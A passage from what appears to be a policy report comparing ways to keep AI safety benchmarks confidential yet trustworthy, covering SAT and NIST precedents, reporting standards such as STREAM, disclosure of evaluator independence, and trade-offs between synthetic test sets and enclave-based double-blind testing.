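The argument also conflicts slightly with Truong and colleagues' own proposal. Developers can learn from a public design what the test measures and optimise for it. Truong and colleagues accept this because a secret design would let a test's owner favour paying clients without anyone noticing. A secret design could also hide a mismatch between the test's name and its content, as when a supposed test of general intelligence mostly measures programming.

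The main precedent for checking a confidential test is the SAT. Its owner publishes the exam's specifications, the reasons for measuring each skill, and studies of university grades. Outside reviewers and testing specialists monitor the questions and the fairness of the results.

The comparison between the SAT and AI tests has two weaknesses. Truong and colleagues point out that students can remember only a few questions, whereas an AI company can store every question its model receives. The evidence that makes the SAT's design convincing is also much harder to collect for AI tests. The SAT's owner can wait a few years and look up students' grades. OpenAI has similarly compared its forecasts with real use for ordinary chatbot failures, but nobody could safely collect the equivalent data for a weapons test.

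The face recognition tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are a closer technical precedent. Any vendor can submit an algorithm, and NIST runs it on hidden images. NIST then publishes standard error rates, such as how often the software mistakes two different people for the same person, along with analyses of errors and demographic bias.

Truong and colleagues call this system the gold standard in its field, but they rate the openness of its design as only moderate because outsiders have limited information about the specific tasks. They rate trust in it as high, largely because NIST is a government body with no commercial interest in the results. The precedent therefore supports using a neutral tester more than it supports making the test design public. The system also depends on vendors submitting their software. AI companies are reluctant to submit their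 most valuable models, though an enclave could make doing so more acceptable to them.

Some researchers want tests to be fully open. They argue that any hidden part can conceal bias and favours people with privileged access, and they would deal with contamination by constantly adding new items. Others want full secrecy because they think openness invites gaming, and that a test's accuracy matters more than whether others can repeat it. Full openness isn't realistic for a weapons test, since the published items would stay dangerous even after new ones replaced them.

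### What evaluators should disclose

A confidential test can still come with a detailed public report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose STREAM, a reporting standard for AI companies developed with 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. It initially covers chemical and biological tests, and companies following it would disclose what a test measures, how the evaluators ran it and how the results affected decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses STREAM to examine what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind included in and omitted from three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025.

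OpenAI recommends that reports state what claim the test was meant to check and what evidence shows that the result is valid. The claim might be that a model can do something, that its safeguards resist a certain attack, or that one model does better than another under the same conditions. Stating which kind of claim a test addresses reveals almost nothing about its items, and it stops readers from treating a comparison between models as proof that either is safe.

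Anthropic's November 2026 guide distinguishes safety prompts that ask for harmful material from those that are innocent but risky, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. An evaluator could usefully publish the number of each kind without revealing any prompts.

Governments are working on similar advice. Canada's innovation department, ISED, asks evaluators to share enough for readers to understand, trust and responsibly use the results (*What information should AI evaluators share?*). According to Bucknall and colleagues, the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI included outside evaluation among its measures. An international network of government AI institutes, whose members include the United States, the EU and the UK, finished its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions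 in AI measurement* (2026).

Reports should also disclose how independent the evaluator was. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR, is a good example. They disclose that they relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and that Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. They also say they made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions. These disclosures help readers decide how much weight to give the review. It came before METR's newer arrangement with Anthropic, which gives evaluators much deeper access to the company.

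Good reporting doesn't settle whether a synthetic set can replace a confidential one, because an evaluator could describe a synthetic test completely and honestly and the test could still produce a false pass. OpenAI's request for evidence of validity is the most useful of these recommendations for judging a stand-in, because that evidence would have to include a comparison with the confidential set.

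### How these routes compare with a synthetic release

| Route | Main cost | Who can run the test | What outsiders can repeat | What outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic release | Building the set and checking it against the confidential one | Anyone with access to the model | The public test, but not the confidential one | That the two sets still agree |
| Double-blind test | Legal agreements and code review | Evaluators approved by both sides | Nothing without the same approval | The evaluator, the chip maker and the enclave's software |
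| Public design, private items | Studies of the test's validity | The test's owner | A similar test built from the same design | The test's owner |
| Evaluator inside the company | Staff time and security checks | A few approved people | Very little | The evaluator's skill and independence |

A synthetic set takes a lot of work to validate but is easy to use afterwards, so it suits a test that hundreds of researchers want to run. A double-blind test takes a lot of work for each new pair of organisations, but it uses the real items. In the earlier example of a false pass, the release limit was 1.5%, and a model broke the rules on 2.0% of the confidential prompts and 1.2% of the synthetic ones. An evaluator who ran the confidential prompts in an enclave would get the 2.0% and correctly fail the model. A synthetic replacement is therefore hard to justify for a release decision that only a few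 institutions need to check.

An enclave can also help validate a synthetic benchmark. Evaluators need to score reference models on both the synthetic and the confidential set, and until now each proprietary model they added has exposed the confidential items to another company. With an enclave, they could test models from several companies at much lower risk and publish only how closely scores on the two sets agree.

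Synthetic items can also make enclaves easier to use. Trask and colleagues include an optional step in which each side uploads a mock version of its model or benchmark, so the other side can write and debug code before the real test. Researchers similarly use the Census Bureau's synthetic files to develop a program before sending it to a validation server.
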